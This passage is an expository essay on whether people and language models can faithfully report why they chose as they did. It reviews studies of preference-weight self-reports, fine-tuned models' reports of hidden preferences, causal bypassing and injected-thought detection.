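| Flat A | 9 | 4 | 5 | 7.1 | 5.6 |
| Flat B | 6 | 8 | 5 | 6.5 | 7.1 |

If the person's true weights are 0.6 for light, 0.3 for rent and 0.1 for quiet, A's total is 0.6 × 9 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.1 × 5 = 7.1, and A wins. If they instead report weights of 0.3 for light, 0.6 for rent and 0.1 for quiet, the report can't be right, because with those weights they should have chosen B.

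An experimenter can't see the true weights and has to infer them from choices. A single choice of A shows only that three extra points of light outweighed four extra points of rent. It shows nothing about the weight of quiet, because the flats have the same quiet score. Changing the scores narrows the range of possible weights. With the true weights, the flats tie if A's light score drops to 8, and B wins if it drops to 7. With the reported weights, B stays ahead until its own rent score falls to 5.5.

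After many such choices, the experimenter can estimate all the weights together with a logistic regression:

> log odds of choosing A = b₁ × (difference in light) + b₂ × (difference in rent) + b₃ × (difference in quiet)

The b's are the estimated weights, up to a common scale. Researchers usually compare them with the reported weights by correlation, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation. The report that swaps light and rent still correlates with the true weights at 0.29, because it correctly ranks quiet last. A report of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1 correlates at 0.80 but also predicts the wrong flat (6.35 for A and 6.8 for B), so even a high correlation doesn't rule out mistakes about close choices.

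### What people know about their own weights

Morris, Carlson and colleagues ran this kind of check on people in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025). In each of three studies, they recruited 300 participants, who each made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films. A table listed nine attributes of each option, such as the size of a home or the quality of a film's plot. Participants then reported how much they had cared about each attribute. The average correlation between a person's reported weights and the weights that best fitted their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films.

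About half of the people choosing homes had relied on a single attribute, which makes a perfect score easy to get. Excluding everyone who relied on a single attribute, the averages were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Decision scientists expected a lower correlation for homes. When the researchers asked 147 of them to predict it, the average guess was 0.44, and only three guessed 0.80 or higher.

In older studies of self-report, outside observers often did as well as the people explaining themselves. Morris and colleagues showed each observer all of one person's choices and paid more for more accurate guesses about that person's weights. The observers' correlations were still lower than the choosers', by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. Two results count against the possibility that choosers relied on private theories about themselves ("I would hate a small home") rather than on memory of choosing.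 Observers who were demographically similar to the chooser did no better than other observers, and people with more experience of renting homes or choosing films were no more accurate about themselves.

It's less clear that these choices were intuitive. Participants had to wait seven seconds before each one and were told to pay attention to how they chose. Someone who always takes the larger home is following an explicit rule, and Ericsson and Simon would expect them to remember it. Morris and colleagues themselves think it plausible that people are less aware of attributes that aren't set out in a table, and the attributes of a film review or a face aren't. So the study is good evidence that people can report weights, but weaker evidence that they can do so for judgments made at a glance.

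### Giving models hidden preferences

Language models can make the same kind of choice when they answer directly. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) invented 100 choosers, each with one type of decision. Macbeth, for example, was always buying a condo, and Thor a refrigerator. They drew five random weights between −100 and 100 for each chooser, then fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on 50 example choices per chooser. The examples never included the weights.

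The models then made new choices, which the researchers used to estimate how heavily the models actually weighted each attribute. In separate conversations, where they couldn't see those choices, the models reported the weights they were using. They couldn't guess the weights from common sense either, because Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. As a further control, the researchers asked the original models, without the fine-tuning, the same questions.

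| Correlation with the weights the models actually used | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random weights behind the training examples | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| The models' own reports | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Reports by the original models | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| The models' reports after training in reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |

For the last row, Plunkett and colleagues showed the models correct reports for half of the choosers and tested them on the other half. The models can't have improved by memorising the answers, because they had never seen the tested choosers' weights in writing.

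The training also helped with preferences that nobody had instilled, such as which cereal a model thinks Jean Valjean would like. For these preferences, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This improvement is more useful in practice, since most of what a model weighs doesn't come from an experimenter's random numbers. But it is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because ordinary ideas about cereal could guide both the choice and the report.

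### Accurate reports that bypass the choice

Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that their models introspect. Fine-tuning might have taught the models to choose in a certain way and, as a side effect, to say that they choose that way, without the description depending on the choosing. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM Introspection Need to Rule Out Causal Bypassing*, call this "causal bypassing" and point out that it affects most experiments of this design.

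The models may also have learned about the characters rather than about themselves. Fifty of Macbeth's choices are evidence of what he wants, and a model that has learned this can choose for him and describe his preferences, as a biographer could, without observing its own processing. Its report would still be factor-faithful if the same knowledge guided the choice.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with open models, whose internals they could examine, and found that a model that learns to choose in a certain way does not automatically learn to describe it. The largest, Qwen3-32B, learned to choose long before it learned to report. Early in training, its choices already matched the intended weights at 0.82, but its reports matched its choices at only 0.25. Later these figures rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had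 trained it to report. With the same training, smaller Qwen models learned to choose about as well but never became accurate reporters, and two of them ended up with reports that tended to be the opposite of their choices.

Whether a model can report its preferences accurately seems to depend on where in the network they end up. As Qwen3-32B's reports became accurate, the layers that mattered for its preferences shifted five or six places earlier. Atkinson and colleagues then restricted training to the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers in Qwen3-14B, which had reported badly, and its reports improved markedly. They suspect that preferences have to be available early enough for later layers to put them into words.

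Atkinson and colleagues also compared 32 accurate reporters with 32 inaccurate ones that chose equally well, and measured how far each model relied on the same trained parts for choosing and reporting. On a scale where 1 means an identical pattern, the accurate reporters averaged 0.34 and the others 0.08. This fits the common-cause diagram, in which stored preferences produce both the choice and the report, but it doesn't show that the model observes its own choice process. The two groups' scores overlapped, and the researchers suggest that an accurate reporter with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", a model that is right for reasons unrelated to its choices.

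A report that doesn't draw on the choice itself can be true, but it is less reliable. Someone who has learned to say "I always go for the light" when choosing a home will say it even when a very low rent decided the choice. Morris and Plunkett likewise argue that a model's stored knowledge about itself may fail in situations unlike those it was trained on.

### Insiders and outsiders

Privileged access means having information about oneself that an outside observer lacks. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested for it by fine-tuning one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations and training a second model on the same facts about the first. The first model predicted its own behaviour better than the second did. But predicting an answer is easier than explaining it, because, as Plunkett and colleagues note, a model could compute the answer internally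 and then report the part it was asked about. The flat hunter can likewise predict which flat they would choose by choosing one, without knowing why they chose it.

Other researchers have tested whether models have privileged knowledge of themselves and found no sign of it. Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, asked models questions such as whether a sentence is grammatical. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a model's answers tracked its own sentence probabilities no better than they tracked those of other models. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, had models write a sentence and then judge their own temperature, a setting that controls how random their output is. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) reports that after writing a "crazy"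 sentence, a model generally reported a high temperature whatever the setting was, and that a different model reading the same text judged the temperature just as well.

Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change their behaviour. The training worked, and it carried over to planted hints, which weren't in the training data. But when Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B were each trained on data about the other, each predicted the other's behaviour as well as that model predicted its own. Training models to write full explanations was less successful. On new cases, the explanations helped weak models predict the behaviour but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

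The best evidence that models have an advantage in explaining themselves comes from *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* by Li, Guo and colleagues (2025). They trained models to describe what a feature inside Llama-3.1-8B responds to, to predict what happens when part of its internal state is replaced, and to predict whether removing part of the input would change its answer. The third task is the closest to naming the factors behind an answer. On all three, Llama-3.1-8B generally explained itself better than other models explained it. In the feature task, a judge scored its descriptions 76.2 out of 100, compared with 70.3 for Qwen3-8B and at most 74.1 for a Llama model almost nine times as large.

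But Llama-3-8B, the previous version of the same model, scored 77.0. The advantage seems to come from having similar internals, which closely related models share. The experimenters also gave the explaining model each feature as an input, so it had to interpret the feature but not find it in itself.

An insider's report can still be true, because the flat hunter can learn that light matters most to them the same way an outsider would.

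### Noticing an injected thought

Another way to test whether a model can observe its own states is to change them directly. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added the pattern of activations that represents a concept to Claude's activations and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. According to *Introspection or entropy?*, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 answered yes and named the concept in about 20% of trials when the injection was at the most effective layer and strength.

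When a model says yes, it detects an injected thought, and then names the thought, Morris and Plunkett think the "yes" is more telling than the name. Adding "oceans" to a model's activations makes it likely to mention oceans anyway, but nothing about oceans should make it claim that someone has injected a thought. A reader of their post objected that a model inclined to talk about oceans might say yes just to get a chance to do so. Lindsey then changed the prompt so that the model would get to discuss a concept whichever answer it gave, and the results were similar.

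Later studies suggest that models detect injections only in a quite unspecific way. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found that large open models could detect an injection without reliably identifying the concept, and often guessed something common and concrete, such as an apple. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added trials in which the researchers injected nothing and instead told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often reported an injection in these trials too. They still couldn't tell the two cases apart when given "manipulated prompt" as a third answer.

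*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found moderate detection rates with no false alarms, so the models weren't simply saying yes to everything. Models may also detect more than they normally report. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), a model denied the injection even though the injection was clearly detectable in its internal states. Giving the model accurate information about how introspection works in AI raised its sensitivity from 0.3% to 39.9%, with hardly any more false alarms. So a model may fail to mention an influence because of how someone asked, as people did in the photograph experiments until an interviewer took them back to the moment of choosing.

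But a faithful rationale has to name the right influence, which takes more than a sense that something is unusual. Suppose the flat hunter feels that something besides light and rent swayed them, and says it was the kitchen when it was the smell of fresh bread. They are right that there was another influence, but their rationale names the wrong one.

### Weights as a summary of choices

Even accurate weights may summarize a person's choices without describing how the person made them. Morris and colleagues found that a weighted sum best described only 40% of their participants. The others used shortcuts, such as going by one attribute or giving equal weight to every attribute they cared about. The fitted models also assume that a person's weights stay the same over 100 choices and that attributes don't interact, although the researchers saw no sign of serious violations.

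A person choosing between two flats might pick the one with more light, unless the flats' scores for light are within a point of each other, in which case they pick the cheaper one. They never multiply or add anything, but a regression on their choices would still give light a large weight and rent a smaller one, and it would predict many of their choices correctly.

The objection is right that "light counted twice as much as rent" doesn't describe steps. In Marr's terms, it describes the function and leaves the algorithm open. A rationale meant only to describe factors doesn't need to describe steps, but it does imply what the speaker would have chosen if the flats had been different. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, raising A's rent enough to cut its rent score from 4 to 1 would lower its total to 6.2, and B would score higher. The person with the shortcut would still take A, so for them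 the weights are wrong even as an account of factors, and "I went by the light" is right.

People seem to know less about how they combine attributes than about which ones matter. Morris and colleagues also asked participants which shortcuts they had used. Between 35% and 47% described their method entirely correctly, well above the one in six expected from guessing. More than half got some part of it wrong, though many of the same people accurately reported how much weight they gave each attribute.

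Estimated weights describe a general tendency, whereas a rationale usually concerns a single answer. Plunkett and colleagues averaged ten reports per chooser and compared the averages with a pattern across 50 choices. A model could do well on this test and still be wrong about why it chose one particular condo. To check that, an experimenter would have to change that condo's ceiling height and ask the model to choose again.

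### "I recognised it; there were no steps"

A cautious speaker who is asked why the film review is positive could claim less and say, "I recognised it; there were no steps." This avoids inventing deliberation that never happened, and it sounds like the most honest description of an intuitive answer.

The second half is a stronger claim than it seems, because a speaker who observes none of the process can't tell whether steps were missing or hidden. The claim would have been false of Claude's answer "Austin", which Claude reached through the intermediate step "Texas".

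"I'm not aware of any steps" is a safer claim. From a person, it can be a faithful report of what they noticed. A model's nearest equivalent is "I wrote no steps before answering", which is true of any direct answer but only repeats what the reader can already see. Singh and colleagues point out that a model classifying the sentiment of a text is reading out its own hidden states, but nobody calls this introspection. The model needs only a representation of the text to answer "positive", whereas a claim about how it reached that answer is about the model itself and needs other support.

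The minimal report is also not very informative. "I recognised it" is equally compatible with a verdict that depended on "superb", on "grinning" or on the tone of the whole sentence, so it doesn't help anyone predict how a change to the review would affect the verdict. Readers can learn from it that there is no working to check and that they should check the answer in some other way, but only if the speaker says something different after working an answer out. A model that learned to say "I recognised it" after every answer would be reciting a stock explanation, just as Claude may have been when it described carrying the 1.

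A better rationale for the film review might be "I took it as positive straight away, probably because of 'superb' and 'grinning'." This makes no claim about hidden steps, and "probably" suits a speaker who may be guessing. An experimenter can also test it by deleting those two words from the review.
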